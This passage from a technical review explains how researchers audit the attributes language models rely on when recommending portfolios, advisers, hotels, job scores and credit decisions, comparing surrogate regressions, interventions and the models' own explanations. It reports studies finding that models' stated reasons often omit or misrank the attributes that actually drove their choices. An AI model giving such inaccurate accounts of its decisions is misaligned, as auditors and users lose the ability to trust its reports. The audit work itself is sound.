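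The rules also spread their weight over several attributes. If an agent's five weights are evenly spaced, the largest has a third of the total and FC is 0.24, close to the minimum of 0.20 for five attributes. The study shows that a regression can recover a rule with several important attributes, but it gives little evidence about rules in which one attribute has 88% of the importance. A researcher could train a language model on some concentrated rules and some with interactions, have it return portfolio percentages, and run the whole audit on its answers. These known cases could also be used to set a threshold for FC.

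### What the models reported about their weights

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the two models to rate, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily they had weighted each attribute. They asked in separate conversations so that the models could not infer the weights from choices they had just made. They averaged ten reports for each agent. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without the extra training, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

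The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlation for 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues put the best comparable result for people at about 0.80.

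Some of this improvement may come from using the scale correctly. Before the second round of training, a model might have reported 80 for a vacuum cleaner's noise level to indicate that noise mattered a lot, but the scoring would count that as a strong preference for louder vacuum cleaners. Examples of correct reports would fix this error without making the model any better at detecting what drives its choices.

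In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but note that the models might be retrieving stored facts about their preferences rather than monitoring their decisions. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* explains how this could happen. Training a model to take risks might also teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking, and it would then keep giving that description even if its behaviour changed.

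An auditor can use an accurate report however the model produced it, but a stored description may not hold for clients unlike those in the training data. Models that had not been trained in self-report also gave reports too inaccurate to replace a surrogate. Their reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with the estimated weights, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variance.

### Changing one attribute or keeping only one

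A researcher can also measure an attribute's influence by changing it and asking the model again, which requires neither a surrogate nor a self-report. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY did this for recommendations of financial advisers. They invented 100 clients with 18 attributes, including financial goals, investible assets, age and marital status but not risk tolerance. Each language model chose the best of 13 advisers for each client and named the three attributes that had most influenced its choice. They counted GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four of their eight models. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

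An attribute is necessary, in their sense, if changing it changes the recommendation. To calculate the necessity score of attribute $f$, they replaced its value with a contrasting one, left the other 17 attributes alone and asked three times:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M\left(x_{-f}^{(t)}\right) \neq y\right]$$

Here $y$ is the adviser the model originally chose, $M(x_{-f}^{(t)})$ is its choice on trial $t$ with the changed profile, and $n$ is the number of valid answers, normally three. The bracket equals 1 if the adviser changed and 0 otherwise.

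An attribute is sufficient if it can preserve the recommendation without the others. For this score, the researchers kept the attribute and replaced the other 17 values with the word "UNKNOWN":

$$PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M\left(x_{+f}^{(t)}\right) = y\right]$$

Necessity and sufficiency scores can rank attributes in opposite orders. Suppose a language model recommends an estate specialist to any client who mentions estate planning or an inheritance, unless the profile shows less than $1 million in assets. One client has estate planning as a financial goal, mentions an inheritance under "other considerations", and has $5 million to invest. Changing the goal doesn't change the recommendation, because the inheritance still leads to the specialist, so the goal has a necessity of 0. But its sufficiency is 1, because the goal alone is enough to produce the recommendation.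 Assets have a necessity of 1, because reducing them below $1 million rules out the specialist, and a sufficiency of 0, because a profile that shows only assets doesn't lead to that recommendation.

Among the three attributes each model named, the average rank correlation between necessity and sufficiency was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. An explanation can therefore identify the most necessary attribute but not the most sufficient one, and the phrase "most influential" does not make clear which is meant.

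The definitions of necessity and sufficiency come from work on causation. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without its cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would produce the event, given that neither occurred. Pawar and colleagues instead start from a client who did receive the recommendation and remove the other facts, so their sufficiency score measures something somewhat different.

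Their score also needs a baseline. If a language model recommends the same popular adviser whenever it has little information about the client, it will often recommend that adviser when only marital status is left unmasked, and marital status will look sufficient. Running the model again with all 18 attributes masked would show how often this happens. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a similar baseline in its measure of sufficiency, which compares how often a classifier's output changes when one feature stays fixed with how often it changes when every feature can vary.

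### How large a change to make

The necessity score depends on how much the researcher changes the attribute, just as a standardised coefficient depends on the range of the profiles. Pawar and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. For the attribute the models named first, a contrasting value changed the recommended adviser in 57.3% of trials, while a similar value, such as the next age band, changed it in 41.2%. In a separate comparison, a contrasting value changed the recommended adviser in 61.5% of trials, while masking the attribute changed it in 53.1%.

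The contrasting values differ in strength because the researchers reflect each value across the midpoint of its scale. A priority rated 1 out of 10 becomes 10, but one rated 5 becomes only 6. An attribute can therefore score low just because the client's value is near the middle.

Necessity also doesn't measure how much the answer changes. This is reasonable for a choice between advisers, but would work poorly for portfolios, where the change in percentage points is more informative. For the four clients in the first section, risk tolerance and age would both have a necessity of 1, even though their effects are very different.

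### Whether the named attributes were the influential ones

Pawar and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring of the three attributes a model named with the highest-scoring of the 15 it left out. On average across the models, the omitted attribute scored higher in 57.6% of responses for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency, even though the models had been prompted to consider whether the outcome would change if an attribute were different and whether the attribute alone would determine the outcome.

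These rates are less bad than they sound, because they compare the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed attributes with the lowest-scoring of three named ones. If a model had named three attributes at random and no scores were tied, an unnamed attribute would have outscored a named one in 815 of every 816 responses. Ties are common because three trials allow only four possible scores, so the rate for random naming is lower. But the comparison is still strict, and the highest of 15 scores also tends to be high partly by luck.

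The highest-scoring unnamed attribute had an average necessity of 0.698, compared with 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482 for the attributes named first, second and third in an explanation. The attribute named first was therefore usually important, and the other two were less reliably important.

The models' explanations were more accurate in aggregate than for individual clients. Across the 18 attributes, the correlation between how often the models named an attribute and its average necessity was 0.90. Within a single response, the order of the three named attributes had an average correlation of only 0.35 with their necessity. An auditor could therefore rank the attributes fairly well by counting how often they are named across many clients, even though explanations for individual clients are often wrong. Repeating an identical request also changed about a quarter of the named attributes or their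 positions.

The researchers ran the same test on a second task, in which the models rated the risk of prompts sent to a chatbot. An unnamed attribute scored highest less often on this task, in 25.8% of responses for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. Each prompt contained only three or four risky elements, so there was seldom more than one unnamed element to compare.

GPT-5.4 got better at selecting which attributes to name when it reasoned more. For the choice of adviser, the share of responses that omitted a more sufficient attribute fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the named attributes did not improve as steadily.

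### Inferring what decided a single choice

Freedman and Toni compared explanations with a surrogate, so their study is the closest to an audit like Ross and Lo's. They had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. The drugs were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

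For each language model and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, and $d_f$ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to that choice. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most in favour of the option the surrogate predicts.

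The driver of a choice is not always the attribute with the largest weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2, so safety is the driver.

The rates in the first section (80.4% for predicted choices and 61.0% for named attributes that matched the driver) come from 100 new problems per subject. Asking the model to score each attribute separately in a new conversation gave a similar match rate, 61.3%.

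The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% makes the explanations look less reliable than they are, because the driver depends on the surrogate's prediction. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the language model rejected, so an explanation that gives a reason for the model's actual choice will almost always fail to match that driver. If every match came from the choices the surrogate predicted correctly, the match rate among those choices would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

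In a further analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the language model chose. They divided the choices into four groups by the gap between the two largest contributions. The attribute the model named differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the group with the smallest gap and 11.0% in the group with the largest. Many mismatches therefore occur in near-ties, where a small error in the surrogate's weights could change the driver. But chance also raises the match rate, because the chosen option can be better on at most three of the four attributes, so the model has few plausible reasons to name.

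Disagreement was more common with six attributes. When two of the models chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, the attributes they named matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases, even when the driver was defined by the actual choice.

Extended reasoning raised the match rate in all three subjects for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. It lowered the rate for Ministral-3-14B, but the surrogate also predicted that model's choices less well with reasoning, so the drop may reflect a worse surrogate rather than worse explanations.

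### Attributes that should not matter

Freedman and Toni also checked whether the method would wrongly identify an irrelevant attribute as the driver. They made two versions of the drug problems, replacing durability with packaging symmetry in one and the thickness of the label's border in the other. The language models named the irrelevant attribute in only 0.2–0.3% of responses, and the surrogate identified it as the driver in about 1.1–1.6% of cases. The surrogate therefore does not assign importance indiscriminately, though an irrelevant attribute that sounded relevant would be a harder test.

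A language model's failure to name an attribute is weaker evidence that the attribute has no influence. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers to a question, with one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42% of the time when it was dated 1950. None of its justifications mentioned the dates.

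Baig and colleagues compared 35,223 stated reasons for hotel choices with the measured effect of each attribute on those choices, and found that the models mentioned some attributes too rarely and others too often. At most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned the hotel's position in the list, although position affected choices more than chain affiliation, which appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons. Even so, the ranking of attributes in each model's reasons roughly matched their ranking by effect on its choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85.

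For the same reason, the ratings Ross and Lo's judges gave the rationales do not show whether the facts the rationales mentioned affected the percentages.

### Testing the disagreements directly

When a language model names one attribute as the reason for its choice and the surrogate points to another, changing the input can show which has more effect. Freedman and Toni did this in three settings, each pairing one language model with one subject. They either removed an attribute from both options or set it to "medium" for both, and left everything else unchanged. In 314 cases, the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred to have driven its actual choice.

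| Intervention | Choice changed after altering the inferred driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Setting it to "medium" for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The surrogate's attribute therefore had the larger effect more often. The models did not always give the same answer to the same problem, so some choices would have changed without any intervention. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The test also measures only whether an attribute was necessary for the choice. A named attribute that would have been sufficient could fail the test because another attribute supported the same option.

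Two of the settings also allow a check on the importance shares. Freedman and Toni calculated each attribute's share of the surrogate's weights and compared it with its share of the total effect when they set each attribute to "medium" in turn.

| Model and subject | Attribute | Share of surrogate weights | Share of intervention effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, policy | Effectiveness | 39.9% | 44.6% |
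| | Compliance | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| | Safety | 21.6% | 20.1% |
| | Ease of implementation | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B, software | Reliability | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| | Capability | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| | Maintainability | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| | Ease of adoption | 13.9% | 13.4% |

No share differs by more than five percentage points. For policy, FC would be 0.28 from the surrogate and 0.30 from the interventions. For software, it would be 0.28 and 0.29. This is good evidence that coefficient shares can describe real effects when a few attributes vary independently. However, these rules, like the weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained in, are far less concentrated than GPT-4o's equity allocations, and the study did not test shares from a random forest.

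### When the surrogate is the one in error

A surrogate can disagree with an intervention because the surrogate averages over different groups of clients. In the earlier example, age mattered only for aggressive clients, so the regression's single age effect was wrong for both groups. Changing age directly would reveal this error, but only if the researcher compares the results with the surrogate client by client or within groups, because the average effect of the interventions would still match the surrogate's.

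If the averages disagree too, the surrogate may have assigned one attribute's effect to another. Changing the inputs could show whether GPT-5.4's cash allocations depend on liquid assets or on total savings. If Ross and Lo's prompts state both, changing liquid assets while keeping savings fixed would measure the response to liquid assets alone. But if Ross and Lo calculated liquid assets from savings and debt, that change would make the profile inconsistent, and the language model might respond to the inconsistency.

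A surrogate can therefore also fail because the changed input is unrealistic. A profile with 17 unknown values is unlike anything a real client would submit, and a surrogate fitted to complete profiles can't be expected to predict the language model's answer to it. A small, plausible change to a complete profile is a fairer test, although it may be too small to affect a rounded percentage.

A disagreement with the language model's explanation is weaker evidence against the surrogate, because explanations often omit influential attributes. Such disagreements are most useful for choosing what to test next. If a surrogate gives income almost no importance but GPT-4o often cites income as a reason, the researcher can change income and see whether the portfolio changes.

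Such a test need not take many queries. Applying both of Pawar and colleagues' interventions to every attribute takes up to 10,800 queries per model, but changing each of ten attributes once for 100 clients takes only 1,100, including 100 for the unchanged profiles. Ross and Lo's original audit used 1,000. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points and an attribute's effect is similar for every client, this would measure each effect to within about 1.4 points. Suppose the surrogate predicts that raising income from $50,000 to $200,000 changes equities by 1 point, but the measured change is 8. The surrogate would then be wrong about income, and income's low importance share could not be used as evidence of heuristic collapse.

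## What audits of other models and other kinds of recommendation found

Ross and Lo tested one developer's models. Agliata and Hasso, at Bond University in Australia, tested models from three developers and published the results in the journal *FinTech* in June 2026.

### Three models choosing among three portfolios

The language model must pick a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in equities for a client with $200,000 to invest. The client profiles vary nine attributes: risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, age, marital status (including dependents), employment type, gender and ethnicity. The client's name implies the last two. One prompt describes Michael Anderson, a self-employed 28-year-old who earns $300,000, has no dependents, calls his risk tolerance aggressive and wants a house deposit in five years.

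Each model answered all 1,000 profiles five times. The five answers matched for 91.5% of profiles with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.2% with GPT 5.5 and 83.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. No model gave the same client both the safest and the riskiest portfolio.

GPT 5.5 and Gemini agreed on 94.2% of profiles, but all three models agreed on only 72.9%. Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than GPT 5.5 for 253 clients and a safer one for only three. The published distributions imply an average equity share of 51% for GPT 5.5, 53% for Gemini and 58% for Claude.

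Agliata and Hasso judged each attribute by how much the fit of their proportional-odds logit worsened without it. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures this:

$$\chi^2 = 2\left(\ln L_{\text{full}} - \ln L_{\text{without } j}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the observed answers. For an attribute with three levels and no effect, the statistic should be around 2.

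| Attribute removed | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |
| Marital status | 52 | 50 | 33 |
| Employment type | 0.4 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Ethnicity | 2.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 |

The pseudo-$R^2$ of the full surrogate was 0.879 for GPT 5.5, 0.808 for Gemini and 0.700 for Claude. For GPT 5.5, the statistics imply that it would fall to about 0.19 without risk tolerance and 0.35 without time horizon, but only to about 0.86 without goal or income and 0.87 without age.

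Attributes with smaller effects could still change the portfolio recommended to a client. Raising income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier recommendation by 10 for GPT 5.5, by 5.2 for Gemini and by 2.8 for Claude. Saving for a child's education instead of retirement lowered those odds for GPT 5.5 and Gemini but nearly tripled them for Claude. For a client with moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and a high income, the surrogate puts Gemini's chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio at 55% if the client is 28, 37% at 45 and 35% at 62. Claude's chances at the same ages are 26%, 17% and 5%.

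The tests overstate the evidence for the weakest effects because they treat five answers to the same profile as independent. The answers are nearly always identical, so 5,000 of them contain little more information than 1,000. If they were always identical, every test statistic should be divided by five. Risk tolerance, horizon, goal, income and age would then remain significant in all three models, but Claude's gender effect and Gemini's ethnicity effect would not. When Agliata and Hasso asked Gemini about each profile only once, at the minimum randomness setting, the ethnicity effect was no longer significant, even though its coefficients were larger. They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample.

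### When every conservative client gets the same portfolio

In some of the data, clients described as conservative always received the 30% portfolio, so the logit had no finite best weight for risk tolerance. In such cases, the software stops at a large, arbitrary weight with a very large standard error. An ordinary significance test divides the weight by its standard error, so it can miss the strongest effect in the data. The likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem because it compares how well the two surrogates fit.

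The pattern suggests a screening rule, in which the language model gives every conservative client the safest portfolio and uses the other facts only for the remaining clients. GPT 5.5 recommended that portfolio to 48.7% of clients. About a third of the sample was conservative, so if all of those clients got the safest portfolio, about 23% of the others did too, presumably for reasons such as a short horizon. Claude recommended it to only 27.8% of clients, less than the conservative share, so it must have followed a different rule.

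A screening rule is a strong interaction, because age and income would have no effect on conservative clients and a larger effect on the others than the average suggests. But a weighted sum could produce the same answers if "conservative" lowered the score so far that no other fact could raise it above the boundary. The menu could also hide an effect, because its lowest option is 30% in equities. A language model that would otherwise have chosen 10% for old conservative clients and 30% for young ones would have to choose 30% for both, and would appear to ignore their age.

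### Significant effects with small shares

Ross and Lo emphasise that most attributes matter little, while Agliata and Hasso find that many are significant. The two studies' designs differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Ross and Lo | Agliata and Hasso |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models | GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Answer | Percentages for up to 20 products | One of three portfolios |
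| Wealth | Savings up to $8.2 million, debts up to $2 million | $200,000 to invest for every client |
| Measure | Importance shares | Likelihood-ratio tests |

The results would not necessarily conflict even if the designs were identical. A significance test measures whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, which becomes easier with more data. An importance share measures how large the effect is compared with the others. For a linear surrogate fitted to $n$ independent answers, the two are related by

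$$\chi^2 = n \ln \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{without } j}}{1 - R^2_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose a surrogate fitted to 1,000 clients has an $R^2$ of 0.882, and removing income lowers it by only 0.01. The test statistic is 1,000 × ln(0.128/0.118), or about 81, far above the 3.84 needed for a single weight to be significant at the 5% level. Income would be highly significant even though it has only about 1% of the importance. If equity allocations have a standard deviation of 25 points, the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point between two halves of the sample.

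The statistics for GPT 5.5 have the same pattern. Risk tolerance accounts for 54% of the sum of the nine statistics, time horizon for 42% and income for 1.2%. If these were importance shares, FC would be 0.47, equivalent to 2.1 attributes, compared with 0.48 for Gemini and 0.44 for Claude. These FC values are rough because the statistics overlap. The two largest for GPT 5.5 add up to about 12,600, while all nine attributes together improve the fit by about 9,100. Still, the values suggest two dominant attributes instead of one.

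Income's odds ratio of 10 is also compatible with its small share. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises a 50% chance to 91% but a 0.1% chance only to 1%. For most clients, risk tolerance and time horizon make one portfolio much more likely than the others, so income seldom changes the recommendation.

### Earlier and later audits of investment advice

Fieberg and colleagues published their study of 32 language models on 11 February 2025, when GPT-4o was the only one of Ross and Lo's four models that existed. The portfolios recommended by the models had historically performed about as well as professionally managed benchmarks. Fieberg and colleagues found some signs of home bias, a preference for investments from the client's own country, but no discrimination by gender. General-purpose models responded more to the investor's characteristics than models fine-tuned for particular uses. Fieberg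 and colleagues' favourable view of the advice depends partly on whether advice should closely follow stated risk preferences.

An attribute's importance can also depend on which other facts the profile contains. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 one fact about an investor at a time and had them fill in a brokerage's risk questionnaire as that investor. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 11.4 for a risk-averse investor to 39.0 for a risk-seeking one. It also rose from 13.2 for an investor with below-average wealth to 29.6 for one with above-average wealth, and fell from 29.9 for investors in their twenties to 19.9 for those in their fifties.

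GPT-4o therefore associates wealth and youth with risk-taking, even though neither mattered much for equities in Ross and Lo's study. It may use wealth and age to guess a client's risk tolerance and mostly ignore them when the profile states it. The tasks also differ, because in one the model answers as an investor and in the other it advises one. An auditor could test this explanation by removing risk tolerance from half the profiles and measuring the effects of the other features again.

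Bakshi and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4. They changed answers that real households had given, and also described 100 households eleven times each, once for every risk tolerance rating from 0 to 10. Raising the rating from 0 to 10 increased the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model.

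At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age, wealth or horizon. At a rating of 10, the seven models recommended an average of about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. Age therefore changed the recommendation by about 30 percentage points for the most willing clients and had little or no effect for the most cautious ones. This interaction closely resembles the invented one in the first section, where a linear surrogate averaged away the difference between the two groups.

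The weights also depended on the prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the risk question are unreliable, four of the seven models responded less than half as strongly to the answer as before. In Mistral Large 4, the standard deviation of the part of the advice due to age rose from 8 to 16 points. An importance share therefore describes a language model under a particular prompt.

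### Hotel recommendations

Baig and colleagues, whose language models chose among five hotels, measured each attribute by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes from level $a$ to level $b$, averaged over everything else in the choice:

$$\text{AMCE}_j(a,b) = E\left[P(\text{chosen} \mid x_j = b,\, x_{-j}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid x_j = a,\, x_{-j})\right]$$

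Here $x_j$ is the attribute in question, and $x_{-j}$ stands for the hotel's other attributes and all the attributes of its four competitors. Because Baig and colleagues randomised the attributes independently, the AMCE is essentially the difference between two selection rates. Their estimates imply that the models chose hotels rated 3.9 about 6% of the time, those rated 4.3 about 16% and those rated 4.7 about 38%. The AMCE of raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 is therefore about 32 percentage points.

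To compare attributes, Baig and colleagues took the range $r_j$ between each attribute's highest and lowest AMCE, counting the reference level as zero, and divided it by the sum of all the ranges:

$$s_j = \frac{r_j}{\sum_\ell r_\ell}$$

This share depends only on the two extreme levels and does not square the effects. The last column of the table gives the same estimates as shares of variance, which a random forest's importances approximate when attributes are independent and their effects are additive.

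| Attribute | Range (percentage points) | Share of ranges | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 31.7 | 35.7% | 45.5% |
| Price | 30.0 | 33.8% | 41.6% |
| Eco-certification | 11.6 | 13.1% | 8.8% |
| Number of reviews | 8.3 | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| Position in the list | 3.7 | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Chain, recency and management response together | 3.5 | 3.8% | 0.4% |

FC is 0.27 when calculated from shares of ranges and 0.39 when calculated from shares of variance, equivalent to 3.7 and 2.6 attributes. Both figures describe the average of twelve language models. Individual models could be more concentrated, since the effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across models.

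An attribute's share also depends on the range of its values. Prices ran from $129 to $249. If the highest price had been $189 and the other effects had stayed the same, price's share of the ranges would have been 27% instead of 34%.

Baig and colleagues also found a statistically significant effect with little practical importance. They gave the hotels arbitrary names, expecting them to make no difference, but a joint test of the 40 names was highly significant because the sample was so large. For management responses to reviews, they used a more informative test, which ruled out any effect larger than 1.5 percentage points. Two of the three authors disclose that they work for Fandaqah, a company in the travel and hospitality sector.

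### Scores for job candidates

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, audited how Gemini 2.0 Flash scores freelance software developers. They paired each of 10,800 invented freelancers with each of 16 project descriptions, covering every combination of the chosen levels, and asked the model to rate the freelancer's chance of being hired on a 10-point scale. They asked three times about each of the 172,800 pairs and averaged the scores.

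They reported the largest change in score for each attribute, relative to a strong reference candidate. Having one year of experience when the project required five lowered the score by 2.25 points. Having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, a poor match in skills by 0.7, a daily rate away from the client's target by up to 0.6, and a preference for remote work on an on-site project by 0.5. Education, previous industry, size of previous employer and part-time availability each changed the score by less than 0.1. Gender and ethnicity had almost no average effect.

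Experience accounts for about 41% of the sum of these changes, but a much larger share of the variance in scores. The design uses one, five and nine years of experience equally often, with effects of −2.25, 0 and +0.07 points, which have a variance of 1.16. The scores have a variance of 1.69 (a standard deviation of 1.3), so experience accounts for about 69% of it. The linear surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.90, so experience accounts for about three-quarters of the variance the surrogate explains. By this measure, Gemini relied on experience about as heavily as GPT-4o relied on risk tolerance for bonds (74.4%).

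The figure depends on including freelancers with so little experience. If the least experienced had lost half as many points and Gemini had scored every other difference the same, experience would have accounted for about 45% of the explained variance.

A random forest fitted the scores only slightly better than the linear regression, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 on the data used to fit it, so a weighted sum describes them well. Some small interactions remained. For example, Gemini penalised a lack of experience 0.07 points less when the freelancer had an Arabic name. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, it relied more on skills and on sociodemographic attributes, so the form of the answer can change the weights even when the facts and the model stay the same.

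### Decisions with an organisation's record to match

Weller and Barkett had a benchmark that audits of investment advice lack: the past decisions of a court and a bank. They fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty to the organisation's decisions and another to each language model's decisions on the same cases. They then compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{LLM}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert \, \lVert\beta_{\text{LLM}}\rVert}$$

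The similarity is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. If an organisation weighted ten facts equally and a language model used only one of them, the similarity would be 0.32. A low value can therefore mean that the model relies too heavily on a few facts, or that it uses many facts in the wrong proportions.

For 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, the similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 Nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Models whose weights were closer to the court's agreed with its decisions more often.

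The second test used a German bank's consumer credit records, with 20 facts about each applicant. The five language models had similarities between −0.25 and 0.06 and agreed with the bank's classification only about half the time. A regression on the same facts predicted the models' decisions better than it predicted the bank's, so the models were following consistent rules, but these differed from the bank's and from one another's. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants, while GPT-5.4 Mini approved 68%.

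Weller and Barkett also measured the share of weight given to particular attributes. The bank's share for marital status and sex was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.08 for the language models. When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models' share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but their share for marital status and sex barely changed. The models may have avoided using a protected attribute, but their poor performance on the task makes it hard to be sure.

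### Which figures can be compared

The 88.2% that Ross and Lo report for risk tolerance in GPT-4o's equity allocations can't be compared directly with the 35.7% for guest rating in the hotel study, because the first is probably a share of variance and the second is a share of ranges. In the hiring scores, for example, experience has a share of 41% or about 75% depending on the measure. Even on a common scale, each share would depend on the levels the researchers chose and how many other attributes they varied.

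Likelihood-ratio statistics can't be compared with importance shares, or with statistics from studies that used a different number of answers. The hiring study's $R^2$ of 0.90 comes from the data used to fit the regression, so it can't be compared with Ross and Lo's measures of fit for held-out clients. Weller and Barkett's figures describe parts of a list of weights scaled to length 1. They need not add up to 1 across attributes, so they can't be used to calculate FC.

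Odds ratios are difficult to compare between models, even within a study. Random variation in a language model's answers pulls all its odds ratios towards 1, so income's odds ratio may be lower in Claude (2.8) than in GPT 5.5 (10) partly because Claude's answers were less consistent. Comparing two attributes within each model largely avoids this problem, and by that measure income matters less relative to age in Claude than in GPT 5.5. Going from the lowest to the highest income changed the log-odds about 1.5 times as much as going from age 28 to 62 in GPT 5.5, but only 0.6 times as much in Claude.

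The ranking of attributes is safer to compare across studies than their shares, provided the profiles vary the attributes over similar ranges. Risk tolerance ranks first for equities in all four models Ross and Lo tested and first overall in all three that Agliata and Hasso tested. Income is a minor factor in both studies. The studies disagree on where time horizon ranks, so its position is less certain.

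## Whether relying mainly on risk tolerance is a fault

Whether a language model is wrong to rely mainly on risk tolerance depends on how much weight a sound adviser would give the other facts. The law and portfolio theory suggest different answers.

### What the suitability rules require

Ross and Lo argue that advice based on a single dominant input is legally unsuitable. American and European rules do require advice to account for more than a client's stated willingness to take risk. FINRA's Rule 2111 requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. Regulation Best Interest, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that has governed brokers' recommendations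 to retail customers since June 2020, uses nearly the same list.

Robo-advisers, or automated investment services, usually register with the SEC as investment advisers and owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In its 2017 guidance, the SEC asked them to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information to support suitable advice, and how they handle inconsistent answers. In the European Union, Article 25 of the MiFID II directive requires firms to ask about a client's ability to bear losses as well as their risk tolerance, and to recommend investments that fit both.

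These rules apply to firms that give regulated advice, and whether they also apply to a general-purpose chatbot is a separate legal question. The rules list facts without assigning weights to them, so a high FC does not by itself breach any rule.

MiFID II comes closest to giving a formula. If a portfolio must fit both a client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses (capacity), the lower of the two sets the limit. Suppose an adviser recommends 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in equities for four equally common levels of risk tolerance, but never more than 20% to a client who can't afford losses. If one client in ten can't afford losses at each level of risk tolerance, then risk tolerance contributes 405 to the variance in recommendations, capacity 81 and their interaction 45. FC, calculated without the interaction, is 0.72. This is not far below the 0.780 for GPT-4o's equity allocations,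 although the adviser never exceeds any client's capacity. If half the clients can't afford losses, capacity contributes more than risk tolerance and FC falls to 0.54.

An auditor can look for breaches more directly by examining only the clients with low capacity. If a language model recommends 80% in equities to an aggressive client with $4,000 in savings, large debts and a timeline of one to five years, the advice is hard to defend under any of these rules, whatever the FC. Ross and Lo's 1,000 profiles probably include several such clients, but the paper does not report what the models recommended to them.

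### How far to trust a stated preference

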